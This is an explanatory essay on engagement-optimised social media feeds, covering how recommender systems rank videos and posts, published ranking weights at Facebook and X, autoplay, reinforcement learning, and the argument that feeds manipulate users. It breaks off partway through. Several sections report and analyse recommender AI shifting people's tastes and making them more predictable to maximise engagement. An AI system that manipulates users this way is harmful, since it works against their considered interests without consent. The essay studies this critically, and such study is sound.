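# Engagement-optimised feeds and the manipulation of human attention and humour

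## What engagement-optimised feeds are and why they cause concern

A social media feed is the list of posts and videos that a person scrolls through on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or a similar app. On most of these apps, software called a recommender system chooses and orders the items for each person, using data on what that person and others did before. It gives each candidate item a ranking score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. A feed is engagement-optimised when that score depends mainly on how likely the person is to watch, like, share or reply. The older chronological feed shows the newest posts first, and many experiments use it as the comparison.

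Engagement means recorded behaviour that a platform counts as interest. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms rely on it in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may care about revenue or long-term user satisfaction, but nobody can trace such results back to one video. Platforms can measure engagement immediately for every item, so they use it as a substitute for these larger aims.

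Someone might watch prank videos to the end every night and say every morning that they wish they hadn't. The platform records in detail which videos they finished, which they replayed and how long they watched. Nearly all of this data consists of implicit signals, meaning behaviour, such as not swiping away, that the platform treats as a preference even though the user did not mean it as one. The platform has no record of the viewer's regret unless they go back into the app and do something about it.

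### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. Before then, users had to visit their friends' profile pages one at a time to see what they were doing. Users "absolutely hated the change", as D'Onfro recalls in *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016), but Facebook kept the format and other companies adopted it.

Early feeds worked by subscription, so users saw posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow. Facebook and Twitter both launched without reshare or retweet buttons. Once they added them, posts began to spread from person to person, well beyond the author's followers. Narayanan contrasts both arrangements with a purely algorithmic one, in which predicted engagement determines what appears and it hardly matters whom a user follows. Real platforms combine all three, but have moved steadily towards the algorithmic one.

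Early social media feeds were less chronological than people remember. Motherboard points out that Facebook's feed was never strictly chronological. Around 2010 it tended to show newer posts first, but a post from a close contact could rank above a newer one from an acquaintance. Twitter and Instagram kept more strictly to time order until 2016, when both began ranking posts. Instagram's stated reason was the volume of posts. The Christian Science Monitor's *The age of the Instagram algorithm is here* quotes an interview in which co-founder Kevin Systrom said that people missed about 70% of the posts in their feed, and that ranking would make sure they saw "the best 30 percent possible". This argument has some merit, because a newest-first list also hides most posts from a busy user, depending on when the user opens the app and which accounts post most often.

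TikTok changed feeds more than the ranking of friends' posts had. It reached the United States in 2018 with a feed based on users' interests instead of their friends. The best public account of what followed is *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case in which Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia had to work out what people now use Facebook and Instagram for. Meta, which owns both, responded to TikTok with Reels, short videos by people the user does not know, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Short videos from strangers had taken most of the space, and their share was still growing. In two years, the share of time spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on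 Instagram.

Boasberg attributed this to several causes, including better recommender systems. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and friends moved their conversations to texts and group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists filled up with people from college or summer camp whose news no longer interested users much. Users also posted less in public, and an internal Instagram presentation warned that the company was running out of friends' posts to show. This evidence suggests that users helped bring about the feed of strangers by sharing fewer posts of their own. It is harder to say how far the feed itself discouraged them from posting, and much of the court's evidence on this point came from Meta's own documents and executives.

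### Why platforms want more of people's time

Facebook and Instagram are free to use because advertisers pay for them. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $50.08 billion of Meta's $51.24 billion in revenue, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). A year later, Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion. The more time people spend on a feed, the more ads they see. Boasberg used time spent to measure market share for products that have no price, partly for this reason and partly because executives at the companies had testified that they compete for users' time.

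A platform could also earn more by showing more ads per hour. But users dislike ads and use the app a little less when they see more of them; Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described ads to his board as a "tax". So Meta shows more ads to the users it expects to tolerate them. The nightly prank viewer, who keeps watching despite the ads, is the kind of user who would see more of them.

This does not give a company reason to maximise viewing time tonight at any cost to later use, since someone who deletes the app next month will see no ads at all. Meta also accepted lower advertising income from Reels in the short term because it wanted people to take up the format first. A feed may also hold people for longer because it is better. YouTube once rewarded videos for clicks, which encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails, and switched to watch time around 2011–2012. Gamba, Romero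 and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for the switch: finishing a video is better evidence of quality than clicking on it, and watch time converts directly into advertising. Both may well be true, which makes the motive hard to judge from outside, because a company that cared about its viewers would have made many of the same decisions as one that cared about its advertisers.

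Critics of the business model take a harsher view. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson compares feeds to cars, where the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one. A paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further and describes feed algorithms as "good for advertisers first and users second". The incentive alone doesn't establish this, because advertisers and users both gain from an hour that the user was glad to spend. The incentive becomes a problem when users spend more time on a feed without benefiting from it, as seems to be the case for the prank viewer. Evidence is needed to show how often this happens.

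### From scarce attention to a complaint about technology

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described attention as a scarce resource in a 1971 essay, before the companies that run these feeds existed. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon compared information to rabbits, which make lettuce scarce as they multiply. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". According to Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), the important step was to ask how people should divide their attention instead of treating the problem as an excess of information.

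Simon's practical rule for designing organisations was that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or in his words "listens and thinks more than it speaks". The purpose of such a system is to cut the time managers spend receiving information. Simon thought ordinary people had enough common sense to protect themselves from the worst. His father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, and he valued this advice because it gave him time to think.

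A ranked feed resembles the filter Simon had in mind, since it reduces millions of posts to a few dozen. Narayanan defends recommender systems on roughly this ground, as a response to there being far more of interest online than anyone has time for. The concern starts with who owns the filter. Simon's ideal system saves its user time, while a company that relies on advertising earns more when users spend more time on its feed. Autoplay also keeps up the pressure to continue watching, because the next prank video starts before the viewer has decided whether the last one was worth watching.

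Present-day critics are harsher. In eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), the neuroscientist Mark Williams accuses platforms of having "engineered addictive features" that keep people online longer than they intend, at the expense of sleep and wellbeing. Regulators and litigants use the term "addictive design" for features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which they say cause compulsive use. These critics are describing people who cannot stop using the platforms, a different problem from the excess of reading material that Simon wrote about. The prank viewer is not overloaded. Sorting through the videos takes no effort, which may be part of the problem.

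### What the prank viewer wants

Arguments about feeds often stall because the word "want" covers several different things.

A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judged from their behaviour. If someone watches prank videos at midnight instead of sleeping, their behaviour suggests that they prefer the videos to sleep. This inference has a weakness, because behaviour only shows a choice among the options available at the time, and this person chose while tired and already using the phone. If the same person started leaving the phone in a kitchen drawer at ten o'clock, that would also be a revealed preference, and it would suggest that they prefer sleep to the videos.

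A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. The viewer's stated preference is to stop watching. People's behaviour quite often differs from their stated preferences. Boasberg noted that Facebook and Instagram users say in surveys that they would like more posts from friends, but found "a different story" in their actions.

A considered preference is what a person wants to want, after reflection. The viewer's morning remark is some evidence of it, but people sometimes say what they feel they should. After more thought, the viewer might decide that twenty minutes of pranks is a good way to end the day after a late shift, and that only the second hour bothers them. They might object to the cruel pranks but not the silly ones. No platform records these preferences, and the viewer may not know them until somebody asks.

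What a feed shows people may also change what they want or enjoy, which is called a preference shift. If a feed offers pranks early on and the viewer watches them because they are there, the feed then offers more pranks because the viewer watched. This is a feedback loop, in which a feed adjusts to behaviour that its own earlier selections helped produce. After a year of this, no one can tell from the engagement record alone whether the viewer already liked pranks or came to like them because of the feed.

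### Three views and where they part

Some people hold that feeds manipulate their users. They argue that the recommender system finds whatever keeps a tired person watching by testing on millions of people, and that the company leaves it running because watching makes money. The viewer's own judgement plays no part in this process, so they expect viewers to regret the next morning how long they watched.

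Defenders of feeds think that people are getting what they want. Nobody makes viewers open the app, and they could do plenty of other things at night. Judge Boasberg took this view when he described Meta as "giving its customers what they want", although he was deciding whether the company held a monopoly, not whether people had spent their time well. Regret is easy to express, and anyone who trusts a viewer's regret the next morning has to explain why a brief remark should count for more than two hours of free choice the night before.

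On another view, the problem is that feeds optimise for the wrong measure. Engineers chose one with plentiful data, but it leaves out regret. Narayanan gives the example of a user who dwells on an angry video, enjoys it in the moment and regrets it later. On this view, harm can occur without anyone intending it, and the sensible response is to choose a better measure. The argument depends largely on whether watch time reflects what people value afterwards, which Gamba and colleagues describe as unresolved.

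The disagreement turns on five questions:

- Did the viewer arrive with a fondness for pranks, or did months of pranks create it? The same doubt applies to humour at large, if ranking favours some kinds of joke over others.
- Do feeds favour anger and hostility? Steven Roberts of Monash University told eNCA that platforms privilege extreme content "because outrage drives engagement and engagement drives profit". Defenders can reply that people have always enjoyed a quarrel.
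- If the viewer gave up the app for a month, would the taste for pranks go too? A feed might change people lastingly, or it might change only what is on the screen in front of them.
- How much harm do feeds do to sleep, concentration, self-control and mood, and does it fall on most users or on a few heavy ones?
- What does "manipulation" mean? A friend who tells good stories also keeps people up too late. The word might require an intention to exploit, or a deception, or only some influence that gets round a person's judgement, and two people who agreed on every fact about the prank viewer could still disagree about whether it applies.

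## How a feed learns what holds a person's attention

A recommender system can rank prank videos without understanding why they are funny, because it uses records of what people did when similar videos came up. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe such a system at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user there receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app. The platform earns money from advertising and from commissions on virtual gifts sent to live-streamers and products sold through videos. All of this income depends on people using the app, so the company treats total engagement as its central measure of success.

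### What the app records

If a user watches 120 of 400 videos for at least five seconds, the 280 they skip sooner also provide data. For each video, a platform can log who saw it, when, how long it played and whether the person liked it, shared it or just moved on.

This matters most on apps where people do not start by choosing friends. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, point out that new TikTok users get a personalised feed without following anybody, because the software draws inferences from how long they watch each video. TikTok's own advice for getting a better feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". Users can also give explicit signals, such as likes or the "Not Interested" button, but they have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find that button, and many may not know it exists.

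Engineers had good reasons to prefer implicit signals. As Gamba and colleagues recount, behaviour produces far more data than ratings do, and it avoids the problem that people use the same rating scale differently. The drawback is that the log doesn't show why people behaved as they did. On the Chinese platform, a video replays until the viewer swipes it away, so someone who puts the phone down to answer the door may appear to have watched the same prank three times. Engineers can filter out the obvious cases, but they can't do much to distinguish a viewer who finished a prank because it was good from one who was too tired to move, since both leave the same record.

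### People and videos as lists of numbers

The platform then compares a person with a video they have never seen by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for people and items. The software sets the numbers so that a person's list and a video's list match well if the person is likely to watch the video.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. The prank viewer is (0.9, 0.2), a new prank is (0.8, 0.1) and a cooking lesson is (0.1, 0.9). One common way to measure the match is to multiply the numbers in each position and add the results. The prank scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the cooking lesson scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the prank is the better match.

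Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody decides in advance that the first number means "pranks". The numbers start out more or less arbitrary. During training, the software compares its guesses with the log and adjusts the lists slightly each time, moving people closer to the videos they watched and away from the ones they skipped. Two strangers who finish the same videos end up with similar lists, and a video that held one of them becomes a good candidate for the other. The system can pick up a taste that has no name, such as a liking for pranks in which the prankster comes off worst.

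The embedding can change over time. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of that code, found that the system combines a lasting representation of each user with their recent activity. The Chinese platform also takes account of location, season and time of day, so it can treat the same person differently at one in the morning and at lunch. If the prank viewer watches documentaries at noon and pranks at midnight, the feed can offer each at the usual time.

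### From billions of videos to a dozen

No platform can run its best prediction model on every item in its catalogue each time someone opens the app. Gamba and colleagues explain that catalogues had grown to hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, and platforms responded by splitting the work into two steps. A fast, rough method first retrieves plausible candidates, and a slower, more accurate model then ranks only those.

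The Chinese platform narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores these for the user and sends the 10 to 20 highest-ranked to the phone. X works with far smaller pools. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the system Twitter published in March 2023, each request gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the figure at about 1,700 for the code X released in 2025. The August 2026 version gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 allow for posts that fail a later check on whether X may show them.

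Retrieval gets less attention than ranking, but it affects the feed more than people tend to assume. If a documentary never enters the candidate pool, the prank viewer won't see it in the feed, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

### Predicting what the viewer will do

The ranking model takes one candidate video at a time and separately estimates how likely the person is to finish it, like it, share it, reply, follow its maker or press "not interested". It learns from past cases in which the platform showed an item and recorded the outcome. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand videos a 10% chance of a like, about a hundred of them should get one.

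Until recently these models relied on large numbers of hand-built inputs. The 2023 version of Twitter's ranking model used several thousand, describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement. The system that replaced it, whose code xAI published as *x algorithm*, predicts engagement from the user's history using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Engineers now have less need to guess which facts about a post will matter, but they are also less able to explain why a particular post did well.

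### The ranking score

A set of predictions is not yet an order. One video may be more likely to get a reply and another more likely to keep the person watching to the end, so the platform has to decide how much each of these is worth. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = the sum, over all actions k, of w_k × P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that the person takes action k, and w_k is the weight, or number of points, that the platform gives to that action. The score is the expected number of points from showing the item once.

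In an invented example, a platform gives 5 points for finishing a video, 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. It has to rank two videos, a joke many people would enjoy and a provocation many would want to answer.

| | P(finish) | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.15 | 3.105 |
| Provocation | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.57 | 2.85 |

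With the first set of weights, the joke scores 5 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.005 = 3.15. The provocation scores 5 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.08 = 3.57 and ranks first, although people are less likely to finish it and much less likely to like it. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 1 and nothing else changes, the joke ranks first, by 3.105 to 2.85. The two videos tie when the reply weight is 4.4.

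Li and Gao make the same distinction in their account of X, between forecasting how people will react and setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform. On the Chinese platform, the company's business goals determine the weights. Saying that "the algorithm" prefers provocations is therefore a little misleading, since the preference in this example comes from a weight that someone set.

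Adding everything up also means that any action can stand in for any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. A post that nobody would reply to can still reach the top if enough people would like or repost it. Li and Gao regard this as a flaw, because they treat likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies as signs of thought. Their view of likes and reposts seems fair, but their view of replies is more doubtful, since many replies to a provocation take about as much thought as a like.

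The example also suggests that weights matter more than they often do. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking for replies, reposts, likes and quotes, then applied the weights that X published in August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. The order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the two versions. Posts that attract one kind of engagement tend to attract the others, so most pairs do not swap places as the joke and the provocation do. Changing the weights matters most for posts that get a lot of one kind of engagement and little of the others.

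### Weights that platforms have used

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, reported from internal documents that Facebook began in 2017 to give a post as much credit for each reaction, whether "haha" or "angry", as for five likes, because it believed that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. Facebook lowered the value of every reaction to four likes in 2018. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each.

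X has published its weights intermittently. In the 2023 release, a like was worth 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75, as much as 150 likes. The formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once before the article appeared.

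X replaced that system with the transformer-based one and published its code in January 2026. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, quotes the developers as writing that they had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), X added a file with its working weights on 13 August 2026. The company has since revised the weights several times. The latest figures, from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, rest only on the reading of Mick, an X user who goes through every release with the AI model Claude.

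| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that people therefore made a mistake after the August release when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose, to take invented figures, a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight,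 and the code gives this as one of the reasons the weights differ.

The same caution applies to changes over time. Between August and December, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick presents this as a heavier penalty for posts that people don't want, and in absolute terms it is. But the like weight rose proportionally more, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 predicted likes to 79. Whether posts that bore people do worse than they did in the summer depends on which other predictions they compete against.

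X also scores the time people spend looking at a post, at 0.004 points a second in the August version. Copying a link scores 20 points, but almost nobody does it, while everybody who sees a post spends some time on it, so the weights alone are a poor guide to how much each action matters in practice. If the seconds enter the sum unscaled, ten of them add 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like did at the August weight.

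The 20 points for a reply to a mutual follow (someone who follows the viewer back) are the usual 5 plus a bonus of 15. The bonus applies only to original posts and multiplies only the probability of a reply, so a friend's post that the viewer would enjoy but not answer gains almost nothing from it. X is therefore favouring conversations with friends more than posts by friends, which is quite different from what people seem to mean when they say in surveys that they would like to see more of their friends.

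Once replies earn points, people write posts to get replies. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and it says that when a post has the reply label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". By early December the software was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates for each feed. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was in force, because the last switch is missing from the public code. If it is in force and the invented provocation above gets the label, that post would lose 0.80 of its 3.57 points and rank below the joke.

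### What happens after the sum

If X ranked posts strictly by score, a comedian who posted eight times this morning might fill the top of the feed. X therefore reduces the score of each further post by the same author. In the August version, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If the provocation came from a stranger and the joke from an account the viewer follows, this reduction would lower the provocation's score from 3.57 to 2.68 and put the joke first, with the reply weight still at 10. Another step separates posts that are too similar. The software that places ads can also rearrange posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

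These adjustments make it hard to judge a feed from its weights. X's published code has also been incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code, roughly 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Most of these gaps were in the parts that filter and rank posts. For example, that version showed the 0.75 discount for strangers' posts only as a default that X could override in production. The August 2026 release filled in many of the numbers, but the more basic problem remains that nobody outside a company can confirm that the code it publishes is the code it runs.

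### What autoplay and endless scrolling add

On the Chinese platform, a full-screen video starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. Swiping up replaces it with the next one, and the feed has no end. The phone already holds a batch of 10 to 20 ranked videos, so the user doesn't have to wait between them.

A newspaper has a last page and a television episode has credits, and at those points people have to do something if they want more. An endless feed with autoplay has no such point, so viewers can carry on with a flick of the thumb but have to decide to stop. The prank viewer can close the app at any moment, but no break in the feed prompts them to consider it, and a tired person may not do so unprompted.

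Showing one video at a time also affects the data a platform collects, which is less obvious but perhaps as important. When an online shop shows twenty products on a page and a customer clicks on one, the shop learns little about the other nineteen, because the customer may not have looked at them. Luo and colleagues point out that when one video fills the screen, the user has to consider each recommendation at least briefly. The platform can therefore attribute a response to every video, though most responses come from people who pressed no button except to move on. Four hundred videos a day yield four hundred responses.

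A feed can learn from the videos a person skips. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on TikTok with automated accounts that imitated human users, counting a video as skipped when the account left it after between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Skipping alone changed what the feed offered. A single swipe is still ambiguous, since someone may leave a prank after one second because they dislike pranks, saw this one yesterday or have a bus to catch. Across hundreds of swipes from each of millions of people, most of the chance influences average out. Late-night tiredness doesn't average out in the same way, because it affects many swipes in the same direction.

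### Retraining on the response

The software logs the new responses, updates its embeddings and predictions, and uses them to choose the next feed. This feedback loop works well for videos that the system already shows, because the viewer's responses soon reveal any mistake in the predictions. If the model predicts that the viewer will love a run of prank videos and the viewer skips them all, the estimate falls.

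This feedback works badly for videos that the system does not show. Luo and colleagues describe it as self-censoring. If the software underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it offers the subject rarely, the person has few chances to respond, and the low estimate stands. They also note that updating a recommendation policy can be costly or subject to thresholds, so a few weak signals of interest may not change anything. They call this range of ignored evidence an inaction zone. The prank viewer might enjoy stand-up comedy just as much, and the feed could go for months without detecting that interest.

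A platform can get round this by exploring, which means showing some items to learn about them even when others score higher. X does so on a small scale. In the August version, one post with few views from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers could move up to about fifteenth place in a feed. By December, X had raised the limit to 50,000 followers and tried such posts only on people who read the post's language.

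The experiment that Luo and colleagues studied shows what exploration can do, though its purpose was quite different. In the spring of 2022 the Chinese platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it added a constant b to the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost did not force the video into anyone's feed, and it stopped once a user had received one reminder. In the sample, 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others. Late-night use rose instead of falling. Luo and colleagues suggest that some users liked celebrity videos more than the system had estimated, and that their responses led it to show more of them after the campaign had finished. They inferred this from changes in what people were shown and watched, since the platform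 did not give them access to its training process. The explanation fits how the rest of the system works, because when someone watches a famous actor's plea for sleep to the end, the software records only that they finished a video featuring a famous actor.

### Planning beyond the next action

The systems described so far evaluate each video separately. The model predicts how a person will respond to a video now, and the feed shows the videos with the best predicted responses. Such a system cannot detect when a video that holds someone's attention tonight makes them less likely to come back tomorrow.

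Reinforcement learning is a way of training software on the results of a series of choices. Instead of maximising the points from one item, the system tries to maximise the total

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where r_0 is the reward now, r_1 is the reward at the next step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at zero only the present matters.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a visit tomorrow is worth 10 points to the platform after any discount, and that the viewer has a 90% chance of returning after the joke and an 80% chance after the provocation. The provocation still scores higher tonight, by 3.57 to 3.15. With tomorrow included, the joke is worth 3.15 + 9 = 12.15 and the provocation 3.57 + 8 = 11.57, so a system trained on these totals would choose the joke without any change to the reply weight.

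When someone watches 400 videos in an evening and later returns to the app, nobody can tell which video brought them back. Reinforcement learning looks for patterns across a very large number of evenings, though these patterns are faint and slow to appear. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that was rewarded when users returned to the app sooner. Instead of picking videos directly, the system chose the weights in the ranking score, which a company once set by hand. It chose them anew for each request, so the value of a predicted like could vary from one person and moment to another.

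Generative recommenders, a newer approach, do away with separate retrieval and ranking stages. They represent each video as a short string of codes and produce the codes of the next videos to show, much as a language model produces the next words of a sentence. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one that the company first trained on users' viewing histories and then improved by reinforcement learning. It was handling about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou and a lighter version of the app, where it raised time spent, already a very large number of hours, by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively.

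A feed trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan ahead. OneRec's main reward came from a model that combined predictions of how a user would respond to each video, much like the weighted sum it replaced. The choice of reward matters more than the training method. Rewarding return visits can steer a feed away from videos that people regret, as long as regret keeps them away. It can also lead the feed to shift people's tastes towards whatever brings them back most reliably. Such a system would receive the full reward for the prank viewer, who regrets the pranks every morning but returns every night.

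## The view that feeds manipulate their users

A feed trained to bring the prank viewer back every night can get better at finding videos the viewer already likes. It can also show a series of videos that shifts the viewer's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. Many people who accuse feeds of manipulation mean this second method. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a widely used artificial intelligence textbook, has made the best-known argument that feeds manipulate users this way.

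### Changing the person to get the click

In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded soon after his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said that the way to maximise clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next. He thinks the obvious defence of feeds overlooks this more profitable strategy. According to that defence, a company that wants clicks has to send people things that interest them, and there seems to be little wrong with that.

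Russell's reasoning is roughly as follows. The software represents a person only as a history of perhaps a thousand items and the responses to them. Training searches for a rule that picks the next item from that history, and it favours rules that produce the most clicks over the long run. Some people's clicks are easier to predict than others', so a feed wastes fewer recommendations on them. Each item also slightly changes the person who sees it. A rule that moves people towards predictable tastes will therefore get more clicks than a rule that leaves them alone, and training will tend to find it. The New Statesman quotes Russell's summary that the software learns to modify the user's mind "by making the user more predictable". He gives people with extreme preferences as an example of predictable users.

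On this view, feeds can manipulate users without anyone intending it. Russell calls the manipulation a by-product and gives the companies some benefit of the doubt, though he adds that there is pressure to leave an algorithm alone when it earns a lot of money. He also thinks small effects add up, since a feed can nudge the same person hundreds of times a day.

The weakest part of the argument is the size of the incentive to change people's tastes. Changing someone's taste is slow, and the results are noisy. A company may gain far more clicks, far sooner, by learning what people already like, so the incentive could exist but be too weak to affect training. Russell is more careful than some of his phrasing suggests. He based his statement that algorithms have learnt to manipulate people on "the mathematical models that we built". In the same interview, he said the available data were suggestive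 but "not conclusive", because the companies hold the records of what people saw and clicked.

### Ten clips of comedy

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a feed can show a viewer either varied comedy or shock comedy. Each varied clip has an expected engagement of 0.6. Shock clips start at 0.5, but each one the viewer watches raises the expected engagement of the next by 0.05, up to 0.9.

A system that plans one clip ahead compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows varied comedy. The viewer never sees shock comedy, so its value never rises, and the system makes the same choice ten times for a total of 6.0. A system that plans ten clips ahead compares whole sequences. Ten shock clips are worth 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.6 + 0.65 + 0.7 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 7.2, so it shows shock comedy from the start.

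| Clips shown | Total from varied comedy | Total from shock comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The planning system takes a loss on the first two clips because the later ones more than make up for it. With these numbers, planning six clips ahead is enough to make shock comedy the better choice.

The example leaves open whether the viewer is worse off. People acquire tastes all the time, and the same arithmetic would apply to a feed that got someone into opera. The change is troubling because the system selects it to raise engagement, without consulting the viewer. Whether that is enough to count as manipulation depends on the definition.

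### Working against the viewer's own aims

Other critics make a complaint that holds even if no one's taste changes. James Williams of the University of Oxford argues that digital technologies favour people's impulses over their intentions. Stanford (2018), announcing a workshop on his book, quotes him as saying that they direct people towards "goals that may or may not align with our own". In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams objects to calling the resulting harms distractions, because he thinks they damage "the integrity of the human will". On his account, the prank viewer could like pranks as much as they did a year ago and still have a grievance, because autoplay helped keep them watching past midnight, when they had meant to be asleep.

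Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made a similar case in written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019. He had been a magician as a child, and he told the senators that a magician needs only to know the audience's weaknesses, not to be cleverer than the audience. He argued that pulling down to refresh a feed works like a slot machine, and that infinite scroll removes the cues that prompt people to stop. He described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which companies compete for a fixed supply of attention and each has to appeal to more basic instincts than the last.

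Harris also described YouTube as building a "voodoo doll" of each viewer from their clicks, likes and views, then testing videos on the doll to see which would keep the person watching. Metaphor aside, this is a fair description of embeddings and a ranking model. He thought a company could control behaviour either by building better predictions or by acting to "simplify humans by making them more predictable and reactive", which is close to Russell's argument. He believed technology companies were doing both.

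Harris objected that when companies say they give people what they want, they treat the platform and the user as equals. He argued that a platform knows more about its users than a therapist or a priest would, and that a third party pays it to influence them. He therefore wanted fiduciary law to require platforms to act in their users' interest, as it requires lawyers to act in their clients'. The conflict of interest is a stronger argument than the gap in knowledge. A good doctor also knows far more than the patient, but people rarely object because the doctor does not earn more by keeping the patient ill.

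Harris claimed much more than his evidence supported. He cited a statement by YouTube's chief product officer that 70% of the site's traffic came from recommendations, and concluded that algorithms had "already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". But people can mostly watch what YouTube suggests without YouTube controlling their thoughts. He also listed alarming recommendations, such as anorexia videos for girls who had watched videos about dieting. These examples are good reasons to worry about YouTube's recommendations, but they don't show what the viewers wanted before or afterwards.

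### Building a population to test the argument

Researchers described the incentive to change users some years before anyone modelled it in detail. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "user tampering" to mean a system manipulating people's opinions as part of maximising their long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) traces the idea back to 2017 and makes the main technical case for it. It proposes a way to estimate, before a company switches a feed on, how the feed would change people, and a way to train the feed to avoid changing them.

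A platform can see which items it offered someone and which one they chose, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate a person's next preferences from their history of offers and choices. They assumed a rule for how preferences turn into choices, and judged each estimate by how well it predicted the person's next choice. They could then use the model to simulate how someone's choices and preferences might develop under a recommender that nobody had deployed. At each step, the recommender offers some items, and the model samples a likely choice, adds it to the history, and updates its estimate of the person's preferences.

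The researchers tested these guesses on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. Each person had a position on a circle of possible tastes, and all of them started near the same point. Borrowing from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences, the researchers let each person drift towards tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, people also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The model learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each.

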